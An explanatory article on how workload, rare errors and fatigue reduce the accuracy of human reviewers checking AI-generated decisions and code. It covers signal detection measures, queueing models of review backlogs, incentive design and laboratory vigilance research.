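# How heavy workload affects human reviewers, and how to design review for overstretched teams

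## What review teams do and how their errors are measured

In human review, a person checks a decision, document, piece of code or proposed action produced by someone else or by a computer program. Insurers, hospitals, software companies and public agencies rely on it. As AI systems produce more of this material, reviewers often face more items than they can check carefully. The items waiting for review make up the review queue.

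Health insurance is a typical case. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the public insurance programme Medicare, launched WISeR, a six-year programme in six states. Technology companies in the programme use software to judge whether certain treatments meet Medicare's coverage rules. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible and answer most within 72 hours, but a clinician must review every refusal. If the software wrongly approves a treatment, a clinician may never see the mistake, though CMS audits the companies' decisions.

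In software companies, the queue consists of proposed code changes, known as pull requests, which a second engineer reads before they join the main program. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's computer, create another queue when they stop to ask permission for each command. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. Since August 2026, an automated classifier has handled these requests by default in new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. People still review the finished work. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents run overnight and engineers find pull requests waiting in the morning. Among business customers who adopted the automatic mode, users ship about 25% more pull requests, so reducing the queue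 of permission requests can add to the queue of code awaiting review.

### Checking before and after an item takes effect

Checking an item before it takes effect can prevent harm altogether. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers this the stage at which oversight can matter most (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). But checking first causes delay. Vorwerck writes in *Running auto mode in production* (2026) that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once an agent's sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

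A later check delays nobody, but it can only repair harm already done or prevent it in later cases. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's AI-written report, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs together, sometimes over days or weeks, and then retrain or redesign the system. Medicare review can happen at several points. A doctor can ask for authorisation before treating, or treat first and face a review before payment. To recover money, CMS also reviews claims it has already paid. Whether a review counts as "before" depends on the effect in question, since a review before payment may come after the operation.

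How far a later check can replace an earlier one depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the action. Anthropic grades harm by agents on a scale from 0 to 10. Something like overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. An engineer can restore the scratch file the next morning, but nobody can take back the leaked code.

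### A team with more work than time

In an invented example, a team has five reviewers, each with 360 minutes a day for reviewing. Checking an item properly takes 3 minutes, so each reviewer can check 120 items a day and the team can check 600. An AI system sends the team 1,000 drafted decisions a day, of which 20 (2%) are wrong. Utilisation is the review work arriving per day divided by the work the team can do per day. For this team it is 1,000/600, or about 1.67. When utilisation is 1 or above, the backlog grows without limit, and here it grows by 400 items a day.

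The figure of 360 minutes is, if anything, too high. *Review of the Irish Radiology Workforce* cites a 2009 survey in which radiologists spent an average of 32% of their working time on duties such as teaching, administration and preparing for meetings. At that rate, an eight-hour day leaves about 326 minutes. The 3-minute figure depends on the question the reviewer has to answer. In an example from EDPS, confirming from a photograph that someone is driving takes less time than judging whether that person is committing an offence.

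### Four pressures behind "heavy workload"

An overloaded review team may be one with too many items per hour. If the five reviewers made all 1,000 decisions in their combined 1,800 minutes, they would have 108 seconds for each. A count of items can understate the workload. *Radiologist burnout*, an article on AI in radiology, defines workload as the product of the number, size and complexity of examinations per unit of time. By that measure, doubling the length of every pull request increases workload as much as doubling the number of pull requests.

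They may also mean that reviewers spend too long on the task, which can happen even at a comfortable pace. A reviewer with 3 full minutes per item may be in a quite different state at the hundredth item than at the first.

Another pressure is the rarity of errors. At 120 items a day, a reviewer in the example receives two or three wrong decisions daily. If the AI improved until only 0.2% of its drafts were wrong, the reviewer would receive one about every four working days. Cancers are similarly rare in breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America. Hiring more reviewers doesn't make errors less rare, because the proportion of errors stays the same however many people share the work.

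Reviewers also have other duties that interrupt their work. Urgent stroke and trauma scans break up a radiologist's day, whereas screening images can be read in long, uninterrupted batches. An interruption takes minutes away from review and can also make the reviewer lose their place in a half-read item.

The effects of these pressures do not always add together. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on watching for occasional signals, reports that in Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline in detection. An interruption that takes up a reviewer's time may therefore also restore some alertness. Most studies vary one pressure and hold the others constant, so a finding about rare errors, for instance, does not show what happens when the pace also doubles.

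### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists call looking for bad items among good ones on imperfect evidence a signal detection task. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies that framework to people who check AI outputs. A reviewer can catch a wrong item (a hit), let a wrong item through (a miss), approve a sound item, or reject a sound item (a false alarm). The hit rate is the share of wrong items, among those reviewed, that the reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects.

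The table gives invented results for three reviewers who each check the same 1,000 decisions, 20 of which are wrong. Checking them all takes each reviewer a little over eight days.

| | Careful reviewer | Nearly random reviewer | Reviewer who approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong items caught (hits) | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong items approved (misses) | 5 | 19 | 20 |
| Sound items rejected (false alarms) | 5 | 19 | 0 |
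| Sound items approved | 975 | 961 | 980 |
| Hit rate | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Share of items approved | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Share of verdicts correct | 99.0% | 96.2% | 98.0% |

When 98% of the items are sound, a 98% approval rate is not evidence of good or bad reviewing. The careful reviewer and the nearly random one both approve 98% of the items, as would a perfect reviewer or someone who rejected every fiftieth item unread. The share of correct verdicts is hardly more useful, because someone who approved everything unread would score within a percentage point of the careful reviewer.

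Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. That may well be right, but the rate alone is not enough to show it, because most of the requests are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic has better evidence from a test with a planted dangerous command, where the experimenters knew the right answer.

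In everyday work nobody has that knowledge, and misses are the hardest errors to count. A patient whose claim an insurer wrongly refuses can appeal. But when a radiologist misses a cancer, as Wolfe points out, the patient may leave the clinic and the researcher may never learn of the error. Even with complete answers, the hit rate remains quite uncertain when there are few errors to catch. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 53% to 89%.

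The hit rate also leaves out decisions that nobody reviewed. Suppose the five reviewers check a random 600 of the day's 1,000 decisions at the careful reviewer's hit rate, and the other 400 take effect unread. On average, the 600 contain 12 of the 20 wrong decisions, and the team catches 9 of them. The reviewers miss 3, and the other 8 are among the unread decisions, so the team stops 45% of the day's errors. If they instead hurried through all 1,000 at 108 seconds each, they would stop more errors as long as their hit rate stayed above 45%. Much of the argument about overstretched teams depends on how steeply the hit rate falls when people hurry.

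### Sensitivity and criterion

A hit rate can fall because the reviewer has become worse at telling bad items from good ones, or because the reviewer now wants more evidence before rejecting anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each item produces some level of suspicion in the reviewer's mind. Wrong items produce more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer rejects an item when suspicion passes a threshold, the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong items and the average for sound ones, in standard deviations:

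d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and c is the location of the criterion. A reviewer with a positive c leans towards approving, and one with a negative c leans towards rejecting.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with a d′ of 2 and a criterion half a standard deviation above the average for sound items. The hit rate is 93% and the false-alarm rate 31%. Applied to the 1,000 decisions, that reviewer would catch about 19 of the 20 wrong ones and reject about 302 sound ones, too many for any organisation to tolerate for long. With the same d′ but a criterion of 2 standard deviations, a second reviewer would catch 10 wrong decisions and reject 22 sound ones. The two reviewers are equally able to tell wrong decisions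 from sound ones. Telling the second to be stricter with the drafts would increase both hits and false alarms. Only a higher d′, perhaps from training or better information, can raise hits and reduce false alarms together.

A reviewer may also stop looking for part of the time, which *The vigilance decrement* treats as separate from both. If the careful reviewer in the table began approving every third item unread, the hit rate would fall to 50% and the false-alarm rate to about 0.3%. By the formulas, d′ would drop from 3.2 to 2.7 and c would rise from 0.9 to 1.4, as though the reviewer had become less able and more reluctant to reject items. The formulas also assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of item. Approve-or-reject records are not enough to test that assumption; Stanislaw and Todorov say it takes graded ratings.

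Wolfe warns that medical papers use "sensitivity" differently, usually to mean the hit rate. Lower sensitivity in a radiology study may therefore reflect only a stricter criterion.

### Vigilance, automation bias and independence

Vigilance is staying alert for something that may or may not come. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect a smaller share of rare events the longer a person watches for them. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, and it can affect someone who has just started searching.

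Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong output when the person would have judged correctly without it. A tired reviewer who misses a mistake in an AI draft has not necessarily shown automation bias, because they might have missed the same mistake in a colleague's draft. To demonstrate the bias, a researcher has to compare people's judgments with and without the machine's answer. EDPS argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, regardless of who signs it.

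Independence is the degree to which reviewers base their verdicts on their own examination rather than on the verdict of the AI or a colleague. Some lawmakers now demand it. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 2026, a health insurer's medical director must individually review every denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it, and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". That wording seems to let the director read the software's recommendation first. A Florida bill, *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), goes further where an AI system has helped to process a claim. Before denying the claim, the professional must analyse the facts and the policy independently of any such system, and must also review the accuracy of its output. Even reviewers with formal authority to override a recommendation may not be independent, since they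 may fear the consequences if it later proves correct.

The value of a second check depends heavily on how independent it is of the first. Suppose two reviewers each catch 75% of errors. If the second examines every item afresh and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 94%. If the second always follows the first, they still catch only 75%, and the organisation has paid for two reviews. Real pairs probably fall somewhere in between, because an error that is hard for one person to see is often hard for the next.

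## Queueing models of a growing backlog

A team that can check 600 items a day and receives 1,000 will never clear its queue. Delays also become serious at much lighter loads, because items arrive unevenly and some take far longer to check than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly the wait grows.

### How long an item waits

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, from the early 1930s, applies to a single reviewer who takes items one at a time as they arrive at random:

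average wait = u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here u is utilisation, and c² measures how much review times vary. It equals their variance divided by the square of their average, so it is 0 if every item takes the same time and 1 if the standard deviation equals the average. The wait ends when the reviewer opens the item.

The factor u/(1 − u) represents congestion. The table applies the formula to one member of the example team, who can check 120 items a day at an average of 3 minutes each.

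| Utilisation | Items arriving per day | u/(1 − u) | Average wait if every item takes 3 minutes | Average wait if c² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 1 | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 0.8 | 96 | 4 | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 0.95 | 114 | 19 | 28.5 minutes | 57 minutes |

Increasing a reviewer's load from 96 items a day to 114 adds 19% to the work but makes the average wait almost five times as long. The reviewer can work off a backlog only in spare time, which falls from 72 minutes a day at a utilisation of 0.8 to 18 minutes at 0.95.

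The formula holds only below a utilisation of 1. The example team, at 1.67, would have 4,000 unchecked items after ten days. An item joining the back of that queue would wait nearly seven working days.

Assuming that items arrive at random is optimistic for work produced by AI agents, which may run overnight and leave everything to be reviewed in the morning. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) describes an approximation for such cases by the mathematician John Kingman. It replaces the 1 in (1 + c²)/2 with a measure of how unevenly items arrive, so bursts of arrivals lengthen the wait in the same way as uneven review times do.

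### How AI drafts can lengthen the queue

Checking a draft usually takes less time than writing one, but Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI drafts can increase the average wait even when they reduce the average time per task. In their example, people working without AI need an hour per task on average, and the times vary little (the squared coefficient of variation, c², is 0.10). With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour on every draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that gets past review and later takes a little over two hours, on average, to fix. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while c² rises to 1.25.

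When 0.5 tasks arrive per hour, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it, because a few long repairs hold up everything behind them. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. Above that rate, the team without AI is so close to capacity that the time saved matters more than the added variability. At 0.9 tasks per hour, the average wait is about five hours without AI and three with it.

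At light loads, AI-assisted tasks wait longer for someone to start on them but then take less time, which largely offsets the delay. When one task arrives every two hours, the average time from arrival to completion is about 1.6 hours with or without AI assistance.

AI can bring an already overloaded team's utilisation below 1 only if review time plus expected rework is less than the time a person would need to do the task alone, and only if enough of the work goes through the AI. If 1.1 tasks arrived per hour in Bartolucci and Vivo's example, the team would need to send at least 61% of them through the AI. Managers can easily misjudge whether they meet the first condition, because errors that customers or other departments have to deal with do not appear in the team's own records. Bartolucci and Vivo expect the same effect from outsourcing or handing work to junior staff, wherever the typical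 task gets faster but the occasional failure takes longer to fix.

### Why a congested reviewer checks less

In that example the reviewer gives every draft the same half-hour. Bartolucci and Vivo also consider a reviewer who decides how long to spend on each one. They assume that the chance of an error remaining after a review of length r is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance that an unreviewed draft is wrong, p∞ is the chance of an error that no amount of checking would reveal, and κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors. In each extra minute, the reviewer removes the same fraction of the remaining detectable errors, so later minutes find fewer. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) traces this curve to 1940s search theory. The curve describes someone who looks steadily, with no idea where the target is.

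A quick look at a draft gives the reviewer an estimate, π, of the chance that it is wrong. If careful checking can find every error (p∞ = 0), the total expected cost of reviewing the draft for time r is

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

K is the loss from an error that escapes. θ is the cost of delaying other work, per unit of review time. At the start of a review, each unit of time costs θ and reduces the expected loss by κKπ. Starting is therefore worthwhile only if π is greater than θ/(κK), the review threshold. Above the threshold, the best review time is

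r* = (1/κ) ln(κKπ/θ)

The queue determines θ. When a reviewer has plenty of spare time, an extra minute on one draft delays few others. Near full capacity, it delays every draft behind it, so θ rises, which raises the threshold. The reviewer then approves more drafts without reading them and spends less time on the rest. This is rational in that it minimises the combined loss from delay and escaped errors, and it can happen even when the reviewer is attentive and doesn't trust the AI too much.

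Bartolucci and Vivo illustrate this with two mixes of drafts that arrive at the same rate, one with more risky drafts. With the riskier mix, reviews and rework take longer, utilisation rises from 0.50 to 0.62 and the average wait more than doubles. The review threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.329, so a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong would get no review, compared with about 31 minutes in the safer mix. A draft with a 60% chance of being wrong would get 18 minutes instead of 52.

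Checking therefore becomes less strict as more drafts need it, and this happens at a utilisation that few managers would call overloaded. But Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to any organisation's records. They also note that the delay cost does not have to rise with the load, because reviewing less saves time at first but creates more rework, and either effect could be larger.

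Under this rule the reviewer stops when the remaining risk falls to the threshold, so within each mix every reviewed draft goes out with the same chance of being wrong, 10.6% in the safer mix and 32.9% in the riskier one. Lijo concludes from the same mathematics that as an AI system improves, a reviewer who knows its error rate and checks optimally will save time, but the same share of drafts will still go out wrong. Quality improves only when the AI's error rate falls below the threshold, and at that point the reviewer stops checking.

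Reviewers may not know how often the AI makes errors. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten hours to fix if it escapes. A reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per task, as long as the true rate is high enough that they still check something. Once the time needed to fix the extra escaped errors is included, the organisation loses about 33 minutes per task.

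Economists and operations researchers studied this trade-off before AI drafts were common. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) modelled diagnostic services in which another test improves one diagnosis while other people wait. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Kremer and de Véricourt, 2023) tested a model of this kind in the laboratory and found biases in how people managed the trade-off. The model's optimal rule is therefore a poor guide to what an overloaded team will do.

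A fixed threshold is also vulnerable in fraud detection, security and content moderation, where people who learn which items receive no review can keep their own just below it. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making inspection partly random in such settings.

### Three ways to spend 1,800 minutes

Whatever rule an overloaded team adopts, it faces a choice that *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an article on governing AI output, states plainly: leave some items unreviewed, or review each one less thoroughly. The example team has 1,800 minutes a day for 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong. Suppose that a review of r minutes catches an error with probability 1 − e^(−0.8r). A full 3-minute review then has a hit rate of 91%, and a hurried review of 108 seconds has one of 76%. (The careful reviewer described earlier caught 75% in 3 minutes. The curve here is more optimistic.)

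The team could rush through every decision, fully check 600 chosen at random, or fully check the 600 that a risk score rates most likely to be wrong. The last option depends on the quality of the score, and the table assumes that the riskiest 600 contain 18 of the 20 errors. The table's final column assumes that reviewers find no errors in the first minute of each review because they spend it opening the file and reading the background.

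| Use of the 1,800 minutes | Minutes per item | Errors among reviewed items | Errors caught | Errors caught if the first minute finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush through all 1,000 | 1.8 | 20 | 15.3 | 9.5 |
| Check a random 600 fully | 3 | 12 | 10.9 | 9.6 |
| Check the riskiest 600 fully | 3 | 18 | 16.4 | 14.4 |

If reviewers can find errors from the first second, rushing through every item is much better than fully checking a random 600. Reviewers catch 76% of errors in the first 108 seconds and only another 15% in the remaining 72, so the team catches more by spending those 72 seconds on an item that would otherwise go unread.

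That advantage disappears if each item takes a minute to prepare. Rushing through 1,000 items then uses 1,000 of the 1,800 minutes on preparation, while fully reviewing 600 items uses 600. The two approaches do equally well when preparation takes about 59 seconds per item. A team that reviews short messages may therefore be better off glancing at everything, while one that has to open a medical history or trace a change through several files may be better off reading fewer items properly.

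Preparation time also affects how good the risk score needs to be. With no preparation time, checking only the riskiest 600 beats rushing only if they include at least 17 of the 20 errors. With a minute of preparation, almost any score that does better than chance is good enough. Field trials are needed to measure how well real scores perform.

The team could also divide its time unequally. With no preparation time, the best split gives each of the riskiest 600 items about 2.7 minutes and each of the other 400 about 27 seconds. That catches 16.5 errors, hardly more than the 16.4 caught by ignoring the other 400. But a team that never opens those 400 cannot know whether they really contain only two errors.

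Missed errors can also use up future review time. If each one later takes the same team an hour to repair, rushing with no preparation time creates about 284 minutes of future work a day, checking a random 600 creates about 545, and checking the riskiest 600 creates about 218. Repairs from the random approach would take up nearly a third of a later day's capacity, and the backlog would grow faster.

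All these figures are averages. The difference between 15.3 and 16.4 is about one error a day, and chance could easily reverse it on any given day.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

The comparison assumes that a reviewer checks the last item of the day as well as the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. Their system, FALCON, works through a series of images and decides whether an AI or a person should classify each one. A counter increases by one whenever an image goes to the person and stays the same when the AI handles it. The person's accuracy depends on the counter. It rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

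accuracy after n items = base + (peak − base)/(1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here m is the number of items at which the decline is steepest, and k sets how sudden the decline is. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. In a session of 200 images, the peak comes at the person's 10th image and the steepest decline at about the 75th.

Sending the person an image can therefore improve the answer for that image but lower the person's accuracy on every later one. A system that ignores this may start by sending images the AI would have classified correctly, and then send hard ones when the person is tired. FALCON learns by trial and error when not to send an image, within limits on the share of images the person handles.

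FALCON's advantage over other methods grows as the person tires faster. Zhang and colleagues score each method out of 100 by its accuracy, averaged over different divisions of labour between AI and person. On a set of everyday photographs, with every method trained for the fatigue pattern being tested, FALCON scored 79.6 when the person hardly tired, against 78.8 for the best alternative. The scores were 76.9 and 73.1 with normal fatigue, and 72.4 and 67.4 with rapid fatigue.

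The experiments used a simulated person, who gives the right answer with the probability set by the curve and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. The simulated person's mistakes do not depend on how difficult an image is, whereas an image that confuses an AI will often confuse a real person too. Every image is equally tiring, and there is no recovery until the next session. For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues used a published curve from breast-image reading, in which the readers' hit rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 images. FALCON still did better than the other methods. This shows that FALCON can cope with a decline of that shape, but not that reviewers in general decline in that way. Evidence on that has to come from laboratory experiments and workplace records, which conflict.

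If the fatigue curve is roughly right, it is a reason not to rush. FALCON's counter goes up by one per item, however long the item takes. Each member of the example team would handle 200 items a day when rushing and 120 when reviewing fully, so the rushed day would be more tiring even though both last 360 minutes. If fatigue depends on minutes worked instead, the two days would be equally tiring. If there is no preparation time and fatigue affects only the hurried reviewer, it would have to cut that reviewer's hit rate from 76% to below 55% before fully reviewing a random 600 items became the better choice.

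### Paying for vigilance when errors are rare

The reviewer in Bartolucci and Vivo's model weighs delay and escaped errors as the organisation would. An employee may instead weigh the effort of checking against the pay for it, a problem modelled by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they find that pay must rise sharply to keep people checking consistently as AI systems become more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

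Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the reasoning in a more general form. An AI's output is wrong with probability p. A worker who makes effort e, at a personal cost c(e), catches an error with probability q(e). The employer cannot see the effort and pays an amount R for each correct result. The worker increases effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

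R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side contains p because effort matters only when the AI is wrong. To keep effort the same, R must grow in proportion to 1/p. If the example team's AI improved from 2% wrong to 0.2% wrong, the payment per correct result would have to be ten times as high, and most of the money would pay the worker for answers the AI got right without help.

Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows without limit as p approaches zero under any scheme based only on the accuracy of the worker's results, although it may grow much more slowly than 1/p. This holds even for more elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy, random spot checks and comparisons with colleagues' answers.

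The proof assumes that pay can never fall below zero. If the employer could fine workers for missed errors, a large enough fine would restore the incentive at a modest average cost, because workers would seldom have to pay it. But the fine would have to grow as errors became rarer, and few employers could impose one that large. The model also leaves out professional pride, concern for patients or customers, and the fear of losing a job or licence. Wharton argues that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the mathematics cannot establish this claim about people.

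In Bastani and Cachon's model, these costs can make it reasonable for a company to delay adopting a better AI, let the AI work unchecked and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Wharton also suggests using AI with predictable weaknesses, so that people know where to look. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making inspection faster or easier. In Bartolucci and Vivo's terms, that would raise κ and lower the review threshold, so reviewers would have reason to check more drafts even in a busy period.

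Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately give the worker a wrong AI answer in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus for each one corrected. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes. In their theory, this sustains effort at a fixed cost however good the AI becomes, provided that workers cannot recognise the planted errors without checking.

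### The numbers the models need

Models can show what follows from a set of assumptions, including results that are hard to see otherwise, such as waits growing longer even though the average task gets faster. They cannot show how large an effect is in a real team unless someone measures the inputs, and most organisations have not measured the most important one, the hit rate at each length of review.

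The exponential curve is convenient but may be wrong. A reviewer who knows where errors usually occur will find many of them quickly and then very few, while one who must first understand the whole document will find almost none at the start. Lijo repeated the calculations with both kinds of curve. With an optimal reviewer, the proportion of all drafts that went out with errors no longer stayed constant as the AI improved. The conclusion about misplaced trust was more robust. In 11 of 12 comparisons, reviewers who overestimated the AI were faster and less accurate than those who knew its true error rate, and in the other they were neither slower nor more accurate.

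Rework is also difficult to measure. Bartolucci and Vivo say an organisation would have to track items after review and record which ones came back. The variability of AI-assisted work depends on rare, very long repairs, so a few weeks of records may miss them. The model also treats reviewers as a single team. AI may reduce the work of junior staff and increase the work of the few senior people who can judge a difficult draft, so the team's overall utilisation can seem manageable while the senior reviewers' queue grows.

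The queueing models and the three-way comparison also leave out false alarms, in which a reviewer rejects a sound item. Hurried reviewers may well raise more of them. If rushing through all 1,000 decisions raised the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 3%, the example team would wrongly reject about 29 sound decisions a day, compared with about 3 if it checked a random 600 fully. The number of errors caught would not change, but about 29 people a day would have grounds for an appeal, and each appeal would add an item to the queue.

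## Laboratory experiments on long watches and rare errors

The comparison of ways to spend 1,800 minutes left out how long the person has been watching and how rare the errors are, both of which affect the hit rate. Psychologists have mostly studied these two factors separately, with different tasks.

### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British air force radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he recreated the job in the laboratory. A thin line moved round a plain white background in regular steps, like the hand of a clock. Now and then it made a double jump, which the watcher had to report. Over the two-hour watch, detection dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly.

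*The vigilance decrement* reproduces curves from three laboratories in which detection typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points during a watch. In each laboratory, about 30 signals an hour appeared, always in the same place. In one, people detected about 85% of the signals at the start and about 75% at the end. In the other two, they started at around 70% and ended slightly above 50%, one group after 80 minutes and the other after two hours.

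These are group averages. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow the smooth curve, so the curve is a poor guide to when a particular person needs a break. In an experiment that Jenkins published in 1958, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Mackworth found that telling watchers how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay special attention had no effect.

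### What makes the decline worse

In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. They analyzed sensitivity rather than the hit rate. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the random variation in people's scores. The average result was 0.73 and the median 0.55. A few very large drops, including one of about 5, pulled up the average.

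The size of the drop depended on a combination of pace, the type of signal, and whether the watcher had to compare each event with a remembered standard. The signal could be a physical change, such as extra brightness, or a symbol, such as the digit zero in a stream of blurred digits. Noticing that a tone is slightly louder than usual requires remembering the usual tone, but hearing a tone inside a burst of noise does not.

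For physical changes judged against memory, the predicted drop rose from near zero at 5 events a minute to about 1.0 at 60. For symbols judged with all the needed information in view, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. In the other two combinations, a faster pace made the drop slightly smaller. A faster stream of items is therefore not always harder to watch, even in the laboratory.

### Four explanations for the decline

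Some psychologists think that watching for faint signals is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which harder tasks produced larger declines in performance and lack of sleep made matters worse. Others blame boredom, arguing that the watcher's thoughts drift when a task demands too little. People in one experiment reported more off-task thoughts as the session went on, and several experimenters improved performance by making the task more varied or engaging. One experiment found a decline at both low and high mental load but none at a middling load. This result might reconcile the two views, but later work has not always reproduced it.

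Other theories combine elements of both. In the resource-control account, the watcher's mental capacity stays constant, but control over it weakens and more of it goes to daydreaming. In the opportunity-cost account, the watcher keeps comparing the task, perhaps unconsciously, with more rewarding things to do or think about.

The decline may also occur because people sensibly adjust their criterion. Someone who expects more signals than arrive will gradually report fewer. In 1978 Craig re-examined 30 published studies and found that people tended at first to report more signals than there were, then moved towards the true number.

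Finally, a person may stop looking for a few seconds at a time. These lapses fit the boredom theory well, but exhaustion could cause them too.

False alarms help distinguish these possibilities. The first row of the table shows an invented watcher who catches 75% of signals and wrongly reports 5% of non-signals. In each of the other rows, the hit rate has fallen to 65% for a different reason.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Measured d′ | Measured c |
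|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 75% | 5.0% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Signals have become harder to tell from non-signals | 65% | 8.8% | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| The watcher demands more evidence | 65% | 2.7% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| The watcher misses 13% of events through lapses | 65% | 4.3% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

If real watchers made this many false alarms, a long enough experiment could distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion, but lapses would still look like a mixture of the two.

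Most watchers make hardly any false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a stricter criterion should reduce false alarms as well as hits, but a false-alarm count that starts at zero cannot fall. The calculation then treats the lost hits as lost sensitivity.

Suppose a watcher's true d′ stays at 4 while a stricter criterion cuts the hit rate from 69% to 50%. The watcher will almost certainly make no false alarms in 200 non-signals, either before or after the change. Because d′ cannot be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, researchers often count zero false alarms as half of one. The measured d′ then falls from 3.3 to 2.8, although the watcher's ability to tell signals from non-signals has not changed.

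This problem has complicated decades of debate about when sensitivity falls during long watches. Swets reviewed the experiments in 1977 and found that watchers consistently adopted a stricter criterion, but sensitivity fell in only some studies, by about 20%. In 1979, Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. See and colleagues found sensitivity losses in a much wider range of tasks, but some of those losses may come from scarce false alarms or from lapses.

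Thomson and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a series of words. For one group, all the other words were everyday objects. For another, some were animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers counted all the non-targets together. When they compared the four-legged animals only with the other animals, the decline disappeared, but the stricter criterion remained. Fraulini and colleagues objected to both the method and the argument in 2017, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that Thomson and colleagues overlooked large parts of the literature.

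More recent studies have varied the strength of the signal, which makes lapses easier to identify. People who are looking almost always report a very strong signal, so missing one probably means they were not looking. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used this method and found all three changes: lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Later studies with the same method found reliable evidence only for the last two, which are now better supported. Sensitivity may well still fall in some fast and difficult tasks.

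### Whether the limit is biological

Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that attention may have a biological limit that training and motivation cannot reliably raise. They point out that attention fluctuates rhythmically even when people try hard, and that it eventually declines even in experienced meditators, who train it for years. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce this decline but do not eliminate it.

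Animal experiments offer some support. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment in which detection rates fell over three periods of roughly four minutes, from about 80% to 70% in people and from 57% to 40% in jumping spiders. Caffeine reduced the spiders' decline. Dolphins, however, kept detecting target tones for at least 120 hours, perhaps because half of a dolphin's brain can sleep at a time.

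Sharpe and colleagues also cite a review of monitoring in the armed forces, healthcare, nuclear plants, air traffic control and lifeguarding. It found that performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes, often with a partial eta-squared above 0.70. They take this to mean that time on the task explains most of the variation in performance. But partial eta-squared leaves out variation explained by other factors in the analysis, so it can be high even when the drop in detection is modest.

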